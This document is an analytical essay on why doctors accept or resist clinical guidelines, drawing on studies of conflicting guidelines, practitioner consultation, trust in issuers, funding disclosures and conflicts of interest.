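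Guidelines can conflict even when everyone who wrote them was honest and careful. The writers may have weighed the same benefits and harms differently, or finished at different times. Lima and colleagues describe a 2021 European heart failure guideline that did not recommend SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs, for one form of the disease. Very shortly after the writers' deadline, new trials showed with high certainty that the drugs keep such patients out of hospital. The guideline was still in force in February 2023, when an up-to-date one would have contradicted it.

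The Spanish doctors rarely tried to resolve such conflicts by reading the studies. They lacked the time, and many did not want the job. Instead, they looked for authors they could trust, preferring guidelines that were free of drug company interests, backed by an institution and from a close and familiar source. One participant suggested that doctors in Catalonia might rely more on a Catalan guideline simply because they were from there. These doctors judged the quality of evidence largely by whether they trusted the people behind the guideline. This is a sensible way to save time, but better evidence may not persuade a doctor who distrusts the authors.

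Conflicting guidelines also made the doctors more doubtful of evidence in general. Calderón and colleagues warn that contradictory recommendations may give doctors an excuse not to change. A doctor who prefers her current practice can usually find a guideline that supports it, or cite the disagreement as a reason to wait.

### When the trials studied other patients

Doctors also accept that a treatment worked in trials but doubt that it will work for their own patients. Almost all the doctors in the hypertension interviews had trouble applying guidelines to some groups, such as the very old or people with several illnesses. Many thought guidelines were less relevant to certain ethnic groups because trials had included too few people from those groups.

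The objection can be sound even if a treatment works equally well for everyone. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) advises guideline writers to consider differences between patients in both relative and absolute effects. A relative effect is the proportion by which a treatment reduces a risk, and an absolute effect is the number of people it helps. Take an invented drug that lowers the risk of stroke by a quarter but causes serious bleeding in one patient out of 100. For every 200 patients with a 20% risk of stroke, it prevents ten strokes and causes two bleeds. For every 200 patients with a 2% risk, it prevents only one stroke and still causes two bleeds. A doctor whose patients are mostly at low risk would be right to reject a recommendation based on trials in high-risk patients. The lower American threshold for high blood pressure raises a similar concern, because it extends the diagnosis to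 people at lower risk. Golestaneh and colleagues note that poorer countries adopting it could face a greater burden of care without clear evidence of benefit to low-risk patients.

A guideline may also be impractical where a practitioner works. Lima and colleagues give the example of an Australian and New Zealand guideline that strongly recommends treating all stroke patients in a specialised unit with an interdisciplinary team. A doctor in a rural emergency clinic probably has no such team, which is an external barrier rather than a weakness in the research.

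The objection is unsound when a doctor has no reason to think that the difference they point to changes the balance of benefit and harm. Every patient differs from the average trial participant in some way. A lack of trials in one ethnic group makes a drug's effect in that group less certain, but it does not show that the drug fails, and the doctor still has to choose a treatment. The same guideline recommends clot-dissolving drugs for certain stroke patients within 4.5 hours of the first symptoms. A doctor faces a real dilemma when a patient arrives after five hours, but not when a patient arrives after two hours and meets the other criteria.

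A sound objection to a guideline should also apply to particular patients. If a doctor departs from the guideline as often for typical patients as for unusual ones, the unusual patients cannot explain how often she departs from it. Recognised exceptions do not explain the low adherence in the Australian record study either, because the researchers excluded them, though some of the remaining patients may have had complications that the indicators missed.

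### Disliking the conclusion

People may call evidence weak because they dislike what it implies. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, tested this with students who supported or opposed the death penalty. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting it does not. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so neither conclusion always had the better design. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that scientists also rated research more highly when its results matched their beliefs.

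Two doctors can reasonably disagree about whether a study is flawed because they started with different views of the treatment. Suppose that 80% of studies are sound and give the right answer, and the other 20% are flawed and no better than a coin toss. A new study finds that a treatment works. A doctor who was already 90% sure that it works should put the chance that the study is flawed at about 12%. A doctor who thought there was only a 10% chance that it works should put it at about 56%, because a surprising result is more likely to come from a flawed study. But the sceptical doctor should still raise her estimate that the treatment works from 10% to 50%. If she calls the study flawed and does not change her estimate at all, she is protecting her earlier view.

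Neither experiment tested practitioners judging a guideline, and the medical studies offer only hints that the same thing happens there. Some of the Spanish doctors said they used evidence mainly to refuse treatments, especially drugs that private doctors had prescribed. They may have been right to refuse, but they were looking for evidence to support a decision they already favoured. A randomised study of funding disclosures also found that doctors' judgements of research can shift for reasons unrelated to its methods.

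One way to check whether a doctor's objection is really about evidence is to see whether she applies the same standard to recommendations she likes. The cardiologist who rejected the lower blood pressure threshold because it rested on one trial was consistent if he or she also rejected appealing recommendations with equally weak support. Golestaneh and colleagues did not report on this, though an interviewer could have asked about the many strong recommendations in heart guidelines that rest on low-quality evidence. A second good trial may persuade a doctor who sincerely thinks that one is too few, but it will do little to persuade a doctor whose real objection is the extra work that the lower threshold would bring.

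## Does consulting practitioners make them accept a guideline?

There is little controlled evidence that doctors accept a guideline more readily if they helped to write it. Many external bodies consult practitioners before publishing because those who contribute might mind the extra work less. In one British study, doctors who wrote a clinical standard themselves changed some of their prescribing to match it. In two other trials, researchers found no benefit from having doctors adapt a guideline that someone else had written.

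### Four kinds of consultation

"Consultation" can mean any of four activities, which give practitioners very different amounts of control. Suppose a health ministry is preparing a guideline on antibiotics for children with coughs.

- Commenting on a draft: the ministry publishes the text and invites replies. A doctor can point out a mistake or argue against a recommendation, but the ministry decides whether to change anything.
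- Sitting on the panel: a doctor helps to write the guideline and can vote on it. She shares control with the other members, and the ministry has usually chosen the topic already. Her colleagues gain only a representative, whom they may not have picked.
- Adapting a national text locally: doctors in one district decide how to apply the guideline there, such as which clinic will see children who don't recover. They control the local arrangements but usually leave the recommendations alone.
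- Writing one's own standard: a group of doctors decides for itself which children should get antibiotics. It controls the content, so the result is no longer really an outsider's guideline.

A ministry could truthfully say it had consulted the profession after doing any of these. Inviting comments is the easiest, but it may bring few replies, as the CareTrack researchers found with their draft indicators.

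### Doctors who wrote a standard

The North of England Study of Standards and Performance in General Practice, which ran from 1982 to 1990, tested the kind of consultation that gives practitioners most control. The 84 people who completed it were general practitioners who also trained younger doctors. The researchers divided them into ten groups, and each group wrote a standard for one of five childhood conditions: acute cough, acute vomiting, bedwetting, itchy rash and recurrent wheezy chest. Two groups worked independently on each condition. *Application of a Latin square experimental design in health services research* (Steen, 1997), a thesis by a statistician on the study team, reproduces part of a bedwetting standard. It is a flow chart that begins with a urine test and sets out what the doctor should do if the sample contains protein or sugar.

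Among the other four conditions, each group received a standard written by another group for one, figures comparing its past care with everyone else's for a second, figures on its own care alone for a third, and nothing for the fourth. The researchers assigned these roles at random and examined the children's care for a year before and a year after.

This design, a replicated Latin square, let the researchers compare doctors who had written the cough standard with doctors who had not. They could also compare the same doctors' treatment of coughs with their treatment of other conditions. Together, these comparisons made it hard to mistake a national trend towards fewer antibiotics, or one group's enthusiasm, for an effect of writing a standard.

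*Medical audit in general practice. I* (1992), the study's *BMJ* report on doctors' behaviour, reported that doctors who had written a standard prescribed fewer antibiotics for coughs and wheezy chests and fewer tricyclic antidepressants for bedwetting. They prescribed more antibiotics for itchy rashes, more rehydration fluids for vomiting, and more bronchodilators, which open the airways, for coughs and wheezy chests. Each change matched the standard for that condition, and either occurred only among the doctors who had written that standard or was significantly larger among them.

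Steen gives the figures for antibiotics. In the table, "other consultations" are those held before the doctors wrote their standards, or with doctors who had written a standard for a different condition.

| Condition | Advice on antibiotics | Prescribed by doctors who had written the standard | Prescribed in other consultations | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute cough | Avoid indiscriminate use | 27.2% | 41.9% | 0.62 (0.40 to 0.96) |
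| Wheezy chest | Avoid indiscriminate use | 23.3% | 35.5% | 0.61 (0.35 to 1.05) |
| Itchy rash | Use for infected eczema and impetigo | 16.9% | 6.5% | 3.41 (1.69 to 6.87) |
| Acute vomiting | No clear advice | 28.9% | 22.7% | 1.22 (0.67 to 2.21) |
| Bedwetting | No clear advice | 11.1% | 9.8% | 1.23 (0.38 to 3.93) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that writing the standard was associated with less prescribing, after adjustment for differences between doctors. The result for wheezy chest could be due to chance, since its interval includes 1. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single row, because prescribing shifted in the recommended direction where the standards gave clear advice and did not clearly change elsewhere.

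Steen was more cautious than the *BMJ* report about the other drugs, because all the doctors prescribed more of them in the second period. For coughs, use of these drugs rose from 10.4% of consultations to 15.9% among doctors who had written the cough standard, but it also rose to 15.2% among the rest. Steen found clear evidence of an effect only for bedwetting, where the drugs were almost all tricyclic antidepressants. Doctors who had written that standard prescribed them in 16.7% of consultations, compared with 37.0% for other doctors in the same period. This result is based on only 36 consultations with the doctors who had written the standard.

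There was also some evidence that patients benefited. Children with recurrent wheezy chest did better if their doctor had written the standard for it. Steen found no such benefit for the other conditions, although coughs and vomiting tend to clear up regardless of treatment.

### Writing a standard and receiving one

The study shows less about whether writing a standard works better than receiving one. For each condition, only two of the eight groups that did not write a standard received one. The doctors who wrote a standard therefore did better than colleagues, most of whom had no new standard to follow.

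Steen tested the effect of receiving a standard together with the effects of the two kinds of feedback, and found no significant change in prescribing, although the result for antibiotics was borderline (p = 0.06). The researchers had based the study's size on the effect of writing a standard and hadn't checked that it could detect smaller effects. They may therefore have missed a small benefit from receiving a standard.

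The doctors were also unusual, because general practitioners had to show special qualities to become trainers and the researchers left out those who worked alone. Steen's figures cover what the doctors did and how their patients fared, but not whether doctors who wrote a standard believed in it more than those who received one. Buy-in may therefore not be the reason for the change.

### Adapting someone else's guideline

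Few practitioners will write their own standard, so local adaptation is a more realistic option. Silagy, Weller and colleagues (2002), in *The effectiveness of local adaptation of nationally produced clinical practice guidelines*, tested adaptation in two Divisions of General Practice (local organisations of doctors) in Adelaide, Australia. They randomly chose one Division to adapt a national guideline on preventing strokes while the other used the original. The Divisions then swapped roles for a guideline on urinary symptoms in men. Both promoted the guidelines in the same way.

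The researchers surveyed a random sample of 200 doctors in each Division before the promotion and again three months after it. Awareness of both guidelines rose, and so did agreement with their recommendations. Of those who replied, 38% said the stroke guideline had changed their practice, and 52% said the urinary guideline had. But the results were no better where the Division had adapted the guideline. Silagy and colleagues concluded that money would be better spent on promoting guidelines in several ways at once.

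This result is less decisive than it looks, because two Divisions are a very small sample and only 184 of the 400 doctors answered both surveys. The doctors also reported their own adherence, which people tend to exaggerate. However, if doctors felt proud of a guideline that their own Division had adapted, they would probably have exaggerated more, making adaptation look better than it was. A more serious limitation is that the Divisions made no substantive changes to the content. The trial therefore tested the process of adaptation, and provides little evidence about what happens when practitioners fix something that would not have worked locally.

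Another trial measured what doctors did and what happened to patients. General practitioners worked with specialists to adapt and extend the World Health Organization's guidelines on mental disorders, partly so that both groups would feel the guidelines were theirs. Practices that received the adapted guidelines detected mental disorders about as well as practices that did not, and their patients were no better or worse off after three months. The trial had no group that received the original guidelines, so it cannot show whether adapting them helped or hindered. It does suggest that involving doctors in adapting a guideline is not enough to make it work.

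None of these trials tested commenting on a draft or sitting on a national panel.

### Why taking part might help

People who favour consultation often say it creates ownership, so that practitioners value a guideline more because they helped to make it. If this is why consultation works, the benefit should go mainly to those who took part. The North of England results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if doctors had instead learned something by writing the standard.

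Consultation could also produce a guideline that fits the work better. A doctor on the panel may know that a recommended test takes 20 minutes and that most appointments last 10, so the panel can choose a quicker test. This would help everyone who uses the guideline, including those who weren't consulted. The trials were a poor test of this explanation. In Adelaide, the content hardly changed. In the North of England, the standards for a given condition made similar recommendations on antibiotics, including those that paediatricians had helped to write, so the doctors who wrote their own standard were not following an unusually convenient one.

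Fair procedure is a different explanation. Practitioners may accept an unwelcome recommendation more readily if its authors listened to them first, even if their objections didn't change it. In that case, inviting comments on a draft could be worthwhile even if the authors change nothing, provided they take the comments seriously and explain their decision.

Practitioners who take part also learn the reasons behind a guideline. To write a flow chart for bedwetting, doctors have to discuss what each test result means and what to do next. Doctors who receive the finished chart may see only the instructions. The Institute of Medicine cites evidence that feedback on performance may work better when clinicians discuss the data than when they passively receive a report. That could be due to a sense of ownership, to learning the reasons, or to both.

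### Taking part compared with hearing the reasons

Psychologists have tried to separate these explanations in research on goal setting. Gary Latham had found that people performed about as well when assigned a goal as when they helped set it, while Miriam Erez had found that participation mattered. Latham and Erez designed four experiments together to settle the disagreement, with Edwin Locke as mediator, and the three described them in *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists* (1988).

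According to *It was science at its best*, an account from SIOP, the American professional society for workplace psychologists, Latham and Erez began by going through each other's earlier studies. They found differences that the published articles had not made clear. Latham's experimenters thanked people for taking part, said who had commissioned the work, and described the goal as difficult but attainable. Erez's experimenters told people what score to reach and how many minutes they had. Both researchers called these goals "assigned", but Erez had been comparing a curt instruction with a group discussion.

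After the new experiments, they agreed that assigned goals led to as much commitment, which resembles buy-in, and as good performance as goals that people had helped to set, if the experimenter explained and justified the assigned goals. Some of the other differences between their methods, such as whether people first set goals of their own, affected commitment but not performance. An external body that measured only practitioners' attitudes could therefore wrongly conclude that its consultation had improved practice when it had improved only those attitudes.

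An external body can explain its reasons to every practitioner but can give only a few of them a seat on the panel, so explaining is much more practical if it works as well as taking part. But the experiments used short tasks, and the participants had little reason to doubt the goals they received. A doctor, by contrast, may understand a ministry's reasons and think they are bad. The three psychologists also did not settle all their differences, and each added a separate commentary to the article.

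### The costs of consultation

Consultation takes time and money. Adapting the guidelines locally in Adelaide cost about 5,600 Australian dollars per Division, on top of the cost of promoting them. In the North of England, the stage in which groups wrote their standards and received feedback lasted a year in each practice.

A delay is worthwhile only if adherence rises enough to make up for it. Suppose a guideline will expire on a fixed date five years from now, and adherence would be 50% without consultation. If consultation takes six months, the guideline will be in use for only four and a half years, and adherence would have to reach about 56% for practitioners to follow it as many times in total. That gain seems possible if practitioners write the guideline themselves, but the Adelaide trial gives no reason to expect it from local adaptation.

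Consultation can also make a guideline vaguer. If members of a panel cannot agree on when to prescribe a drug, they may recommend that doctors "consider" it where "appropriate", which everyone can accept because it requires nothing specific. This may settle the panel's dispute without getting more doctors to follow the guideline, since the Dutch general practitioners followed vague recommendations about as rarely as controversial ones.

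Another danger is capture, in which practitioners steer a guideline towards their own interests. Surgeons who earn a fee for each operation have a reason to favour surgery, and AI companies that helped draft the European Union's code of practice had a reason to favour lighter duties. In the worst case, a guideline requires only what practitioners already do, so buy-in and adherence are high but safety does not improve.

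The North of England standards don't look self-serving, since the doctors called for more care in their own use of antibiotics. Half of the groups met a panel that included paediatricians while writing their standards, and this made no detectable difference to their later prescribing. If the other groups had written lenient standards to suit themselves, a difference would have been more likely. But the doctors probably had little money at stake, so the result is only mildly reassuring about groups that have more.

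Consultation can also backfire if practitioners feel that nobody listened. In Erez's earlier experiments, half of the participants set their own goals before they were assigned new ones or invited to help set them. They ended up less committed than those who had not set a goal beforehand. The psychologists suspected that these participants felt misled, especially when the new goals were very high. A doctor who spends a weekend commenting on a draft and then sees it published unchanged might feel the same way. Setting a goal beforehand did not affect performance in the joint experiments, but participants in a short experiment have little opportunity to ignore a goal, while a doctor can ignore a guideline for years.

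### Practitioners who were never in the room

Most practitioners who use a guideline had no part in writing it. If 20 doctors sit on a panel for a profession of 20,000, a sense of ownership from taking part can directly affect only one doctor in a thousand. Consultation will make the others more likely to accept the guideline only if it improves the text, the authors explain their reasons, or practitioners trust the guideline more because colleagues helped write it.

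The trials show little sign that the benefit spreads to doctors who took no part. In the North of England, doctors who received other groups' standards showed no clear change, though they knew that fellow general practitioners had written them. In Adelaide, Silagy and colleagues surveyed a random sample of each Division's doctors, most of whom had presumably taken no part in the adaptation. These doctors agreed with the adapted guideline no more than with the original. Both studies could have missed a small effect.

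Trust in the people who wrote a guideline may influence more practitioners than a sense of ownership does. Norwegian doctors have reported trusting guidelines that colleagues wrote, and American paediatricians' agreement with the hepatitis B recommendation rose after their own society endorsed it. Practitioners who sat on a panel may also persuade others if they are respected local colleagues. But both effects depend on who took part, and an open invitation to comment does not guarantee replies from people whom other practitioners trust or respect.

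Even within one workplace, the person who took part may not be the one who has to follow the guideline. Steen notes that patients do not always see the same doctor, and that a nurse in an asthma clinic may affect a child's health as much as the doctor does. Steen therefore recommends that future studies try to change the behaviour of the whole team. AI companies face a similar problem when their policy staff comment on an external framework and their engineers have to carry it out. The engineers may not know the reasons for a requirement, or whether anyone mentioned that it would be hard to meet.

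Every practitioner could in principle write a standard, but each North of England group wrote only one during a year-long stage, and a general practitioner needs guidance on far more conditions. An external body with a limited budget would probably do better to ask a few practitioners which parts of a draft are unworkable, fix those parts, and explain its reasons to everyone else.

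## Does it matter who wrote the guideline and who paid for it?

Doctors say it matters a great deal. They tend to trust guidelines from colleagues, universities and medical societies, and they suspect governments and drug companies of caring more about money than about patients. Researchers have tested part of this by varying the funder named in the summary of a drug trial. Doctors rated industry-funded trials lower in one experiment, but researchers detected no such effect in two others.

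### What Norwegian doctors suspected

*What lies beneath it all?* (Carlsen and Norheim, 2008) reports on six group interviews with 27 Norwegian general practitioners. The doctors chose which guidelines to discuss, and they brought up money without being asked about costs. Money was their most obvious reason for distrusting a guideline.

They suspected that the state issued guidelines to save money and drug companies issued them to make a profit. One doctor said that anything a drug company had financed went "in the bin unread", even though it might be very good, and he felt much the same about some state guidelines.

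The doctors objected more to hiding rationing than to rationing itself. One thought it reasonable for the authorities to say that the country cannot afford every treatment, but said that few people dared to say it. Another told his patients that a cheaper drug was just as good and would save a couple of million kroner a year, and they accepted this. A third disliked having to start everyone on thiazides, a cheap type of blood pressure drug. She suspected that her patients noticed her dislike and then got the side effects they expected, which allowed her to switch them to another drug. A doctor who doesn't support a guideline may therefore undermine it even while following it.

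Some doctors accepted the need to save money but doubted the calculations. One complained that the state medicines agency had not counted the extra time doctors would spend changing prescriptions. Carlsen and Norheim think such doubts are probably well founded, since studies of guidelines rarely include the cost of putting them into practice. Another doctor saw little point in saving money by prescribing cheap copies of drugs when companies could lobby parliament to pay for expensive ones that did little good.

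All the doctors trusted guidelines that general practitioners had written or helped to write. They said these writers had no financial motive and knew what ordinary practice was like. Many of the doctors thought that guidelines by hospital specialists had little relevance to general practice, though they did not accuse the specialists of wanting to save or make money. Knowledge of ordinary practice therefore seems to matter even when financial motive is not a concern. If so, a ministry that published its budget calculations would address only the doctors' concern about money.

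The Norwegian doctors mostly welcomed open disagreement between experts. One trusted the Norwegian medical journal partly because critics could reply in the next issue if an article was wrong. In the Spanish focus groups, by contrast, conflicting guidelines made doctors more doubtful of evidence in general. The Norwegian doctors may have found the arguments easier to follow because they received relatively few guidelines. But some who praised debate said later in the same interview that it confused them when they had no time to read the evidence.

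Doctors who approve of debate may not be more likely to follow a guideline either. When experts disagreed, some doctors felt free to use their own judgement, while others thought it safer to stick to the guideline.

The interviews show what reasons doctors gave, but they don't reliably show how common each reason is. Carlsen and Norheim invited 93 groups of doctors and heard back from only 11, which may have had stronger views than the rest. They also did not measure whether the doctors followed guidelines, and they admit that some of the reasons may have been excuses. They point out that British general practitioners had voiced similar concerns about guidelines but seem to have put them aside after a new contract in 2004 paid them for meeting targets. The British doctors may have sincerely distrusted guidelines and still followed them for the money, or their distrust may partly have been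 a respectable excuse for avoiding extra work.

### Which issuers doctors would follow

A German telephone survey gives a rough idea of how widespread distrust of the state was. *German ambulatory care physicians' perspectives on clinical guidelines* (Butzlaff, Kempkens and colleagues, 2006) analysed the answers of 511 doctors in private practice, whom a polling institute asked in November 2003 whether they would work with various kinds of guidelines.

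| Description of the guideline | Doctors who would work with it |
|---|---|
| Evidence based, from an independent institution such as a university | 63.0% |
| From medical societies | 62.4% |
| Evidence based, no issuer named | 59.2% |
| From experts | 57.8% |
| From a network of physicians to which the doctor belongs | 54.3% |
| Evidence based, from a government institution for quality assurance | 35.8% |

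The university and government guidelines were both "evidence based", so the 27-percentage-point gap between them comes from how the issuer was described. Distrust of government may not explain all of it, because "quality assurance" suggests that someone will check the doctor's work. Butzlaff and colleagues warn that doctors may see government guidelines as instruments of control.

Fewer doctors would use a guideline from their own network than one from a medical society, so they did not simply prefer the issuer closest to them. Of doctors aged 45 or under, 65% would use their network's guideline, compared with 44% of those aged 55 or over. A local issuer may put sceptics off less. About a third of the doctors thought that patients do best when the doctor works without guidelines. These doctors were less willing than the others to use guidelines from universities or medical societies, but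 about as willing to use one from their own network.

The polling institute did not record the exact response rate, which is estimated at only 14% to 20%. The doctors also said how they would respond to imaginary guidelines, which is weaker evidence than a record of which real ones they followed.

Doctors do not always trust guidelines by other doctors. Ingvarsson, Augustsson and colleagues (2020), in *Why do they do it?*, held group discussions with 31 doctors at six health centres in Stockholm about why they use tests and treatments that do patients little good. Some knew who had worked on a guideline and told stories about personal conflicts behind it. One described a guideline as a compromise "to avoid people getting angry". Another was uninterested in a national debate about two liver tests, which they associated with one physician who had promoted it. One doctor thought many guideline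 authors were specialists who based their advice on a narrow selection of patients. This is close to the Norwegian complaint.

The Stockholm doctors were unsure what to avoid, partly because they distrusted the source of the guidelines, and this uncertainty made it harder to refuse a patient who wanted a test. One doctor said that clear guidelines make it possible to say no. A doctor who thinks a guideline came out of a quarrel between colleagues has less support for refusing, even if she agrees that the test is useless.

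### When an issuer loses trust

An issuer can also lose trust. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee and appointed new ones. That August, the American Academy of Pediatrics published a childhood vaccine schedule that recommended a COVID-19 vaccine for all children aged 6 to 23 months, whereas the federal schedule left the decision about healthy children to parents and doctors. In December the new committee voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for babies whose mothers had tested negative for the virus, leaving the choice to parents and doctors. The Academy continued to recommend the dose for all newborns.

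The same two bodies had agreed on the original hepatitis B recommendation in the early 1990s, but in 2025 paediatricians had to choose between them. The German survey suggests that many doctors would side with a professional society over a government body. But the survey is old and from another country, and American doctors had long treated the federal schedule as the standard.

Surveys can show which body doctors trust, but it is hard to tell from vaccination records which schedule they follow. A doctor who still vaccinates every newborn against hepatitis B may trust the Academy, or may be doing what she has always done. She may also be following the federal schedule, if she discusses the dose with parents and they all agree. A fall in vaccinations would be just as ambiguous, because parents may have refused. The clearest evidence would be hospitals' standing orders, which set out what staff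 should routinely offer newborns, and records of what doctors advised and what parents chose.

### Changing the funder's name

In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested whether doctors judge research by who paid for it. They invented three drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina, and wrote abstracts of imaginary trials. They sent these to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 took part, each reading three abstracts.

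The researchers randomly varied the trial's rigour and its stated funder. Rigour was low, medium or high, depending on features such as randomisation, sample size, dropout and length of follow-up, according to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) blog. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* explains that the abstract named one of the 12 largest drug companies, named the US National Institutes of Health, or did not mention funding. In the industry version, the lead author also had financial ties to the company, as NEJM's summary for clinicians notes, so the experiment tested industry funding and financial ties together.

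The doctors noticed differences in rigour. Compared with medium-rigour trials, the odds ratio for willingness to prescribe was 0.64 for low-rigour trials and about 3 for high-rigour ones. But they also marked trials down when a drug company had paid. Compared with abstracts that mentioned no funding, the odds ratios for industry funding were:

- 0.63 for how rigorous the trial seemed
- 0.71 for confidence in its results
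- 0.68 for willingness to prescribe the drug

Suppose 50 out of 100 doctors would prescribe a drug after reading an abstract that names no funder. With an odds ratio of 0.68, about 40 would prescribe it if the abstract named an industry funder. MDedge's *Just Say No to Industry-Sponsored Studies?* reported that doctors were 32% less likely to prescribe, which is the drop in the odds. The number of willing doctors in this example falls by only 20%. Compared with NIH funding, the odds ratio was 0.52, so if 50 out of 100 doctors would prescribe after an NIH trial, about 34 would do so after an industry one.

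The funder's name affected doctors' willingness to prescribe about as much as the difference between a medium-rigour trial and a low-rigour one. Its effect was similar whether the trial was good or bad. Most of the doctors (76%) had themselves received some kind of industry support.

### Two experiments that found no effect

The doctors in Kesselheim's experiment knew that the trials were imaginary and that the researchers were studying the role of funding disclosures, so some may have rated industry-funded trials lower because they thought a careful doctor should. Two later experiments hid their purpose from the participants.

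In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues used abstracts of 75 real trials, all funded by industry and favourable to the drug. They randomly assigned 354 French general practitioners to read one abstract each, which named the funder, named both the funder and the authors' financial ties, or mentioned neither. The doctors rated their confidence in the conclusions from 0 to 10. Naming the funder raised average confidence by 0.2 points, and naming both lowered it by 0.4 points. Either difference could easily have been due to chance.

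Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent Dutch psychiatrists an abstract about an invented antipsychotic drug, and 395 completed the survey. Those who read that a company had funded the trial gave it an average credibility score of 4.64 out of 10, against 4.76 among the rest. When the psychiatrists were then asked about industry funding in general, they rated the statement that a drug company can influence study results at 8.0 out of 10 on average. They believed that funding can bias research, but did not clearly apply that belief to the study they had just read about.

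The three experiments conflict less than they appear to. By a common conversion, Kesselheim's odds ratio of 0.71 amounts to about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely doctors' scores vary. The French researchers planned their trial to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, so they could easily have missed one that small. The Dutch results are also compatible with a drop of nearly half a point on the ten-point scale. Industry funding probably makes doctors somewhat more sceptical, and the effect may be smaller when nobody points out the funding to them.

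Doctors may also assume that a company paid for a drug trial unless they are told otherwise. If so, disclosing company funding gives them little new information. The psychiatrists rated the trial less credible when the new drug did better than an established one (4.29) than when it did not (5.10), whoever had paid for it.

All three experiments were about trials, whereas a guideline also depends on a panel's interpretation of the trials. The experiments are still relevant to buy-in, because a doctor who discounts industry trials has a reason to doubt any guideline based on them. The experiments do not show what doctors went on to prescribe.

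### Is it a mistake to discount industry trials?

Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued in "Believe the Data", an editorial accompanying Kesselheim's study, that a trial's validity depends on its design, the quality of its data and the fairness of its reporting. He added that doctors owe it to the patients who took part to believe the results and act on them. Kesselheim and colleagues were also worried about doctors discounting trials because of their funding. *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* (Darrow, 2012) reports that they thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its rigour, not its funding. If doctors ignore a large and careful trial because a company paid for it, patients may go without a drug that would help them.

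The opposing view is that readers cannot see everything that makes a trial trustworthy. According to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians*, companies with billions of dollars at stake have presented their drugs as favourably as possible, and doctors learned this from drugs such as rofecoxib and rosiglitazone. Even when a published trial is large, randomised and blinded, the company may have left a disappointing trial unpublished, failed to report side effects, or compared its drug with a weak alternative. Drazen wanted doctors to consider whether the reporting was fair, but Howard Brody (2012), in *NEJM: Overly Defensive, or Just Naive?*, replied that they cannot judge this without the raw data. In one case he described, finding out what was misleading about a seven-page article could mean reading 8,500 pages.

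Visible rigour is not enough, because a company can choose which trials to publish. Suppose it runs ten good trials of a useless drug, each with a one in 20 chance of a false positive. There is a 40% chance that at least one will be positive. If the company publishes only a positive trial, a reader who checks that trial's methods will find nothing wrong.

This makes some discount reasonable, but not necessarily the one that the doctors in Kesselheim's study applied. The Incidental Economist points out that a list of scandals does not show how much more common bias is in industry trials than in others. Other funders may have motives too. One doctor who commented on the blog post suggested that governments might favour results that save them money. The Norwegian doctors had a similar suspicion about guidelines. Drazen's argument about the patients is weaker. Patients who volunteer for a trial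 deserve honest reporting of its results, and it is not disrespectful to them to doubt that this has happened.

### Do conflicts of interest change recommendations?

A conflict of interest is a financial or other stake that could bias the people who write, fund or check a guideline. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces*, reviewed research on whether authors with such stakes are more likely to recommend a drug or device. They concluded that financial conflicts are associated with favourable recommendations, but were uncertain whether non-financial conflicts are too.

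The NHS's *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, a digest of the review, reports a combined relative risk of 1.26 from 21 studies (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). If 50 out of 100 documents without conflicts recommended a drug, about 63 out of 100 with conflicts would. But this figure also covers committee reports, opinion pieces and general literature reviews. For guidelines alone, Lima and colleagues report the same relative risk with a wider interval, 0.93 to 1.69. In the same example, between about 47 and 85 of the 100 guidelines with conflicts would recommend the drug, so it remains possible that conflicts make no difference in guidelines.

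Even a precise association would not prove that money changed anyone's mind. A company is likely to choose a cardiologist as a consultant because they already think highly of its drug, so the opinion may have come before the payment. A favourable recommendation may also be correct. To show bias, researchers would need to compare panels that assessed the same drug on the same evidence.

Conflicts of interest are common, including among authors whom doctors trust. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 guidelines from Danish medical societies and found that 135 of their 254 authors had conflicts, most often because they had worked for or advised a company, and that 43 of the guidelines had at least one author with a conflict. The German doctors would have followed medical societies far more readily than the government, and the Norwegians thought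 that guidelines by general practitioners were free of financial motives. The Danish figures show that authorship by doctors does not guarantee independence, though they do not show that either group was wrong about the guidelines in its own country.

### What disclosure can and cannot repair

Disclosing conflicts of interest can help, because readers cannot allow for a stake they do not know about. Lima and colleagues cite a review in which 32% of guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts. The Norwegian interviews suggest that openness about a guideline's purpose can help too, since doctors who resented a secret plan to save money could accept an open one. Carlsen and Norheim recommend that guideline writers publish their economic calculations, including the cost of changing established routines.

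Disclosure does not remove the bias, though. The Incidental Economist cites a 2005 review that concluded that conflicts of interest work subconsciously and that declaring them does not improve the research. A doctor who learns that an author received consulting fees still does not know whether the recommendation would have been different without them, or how much to discount it.

Disclosing conflicts of interest can also make honest authors look worse than others if only some authors do it. Every author had a conflict in eight of the 45 Danish guidelines, but only one of the 45 included a statement about conflicts. That statement covered three of the guideline's four authors and showed that all three had conflicts, so a doctor comparing the guidelines might have concluded that this one was the most compromised.

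Better access to the underlying research would address doctors' doubts more directly. Kesselheim and colleagues called for trials to make their protocols and data available, report all their results and have independent experts review the outcomes. American Medical News (2012) listed similar proposals that medical journals and drug companies made jointly that year, including giving authors access to complete study data. Few practising doctors would read the data themselves, but a company has less to gain from hiding bad results if it knows independent researchers will check its work. Guideline panels could also use those checks when they grade the evidence.

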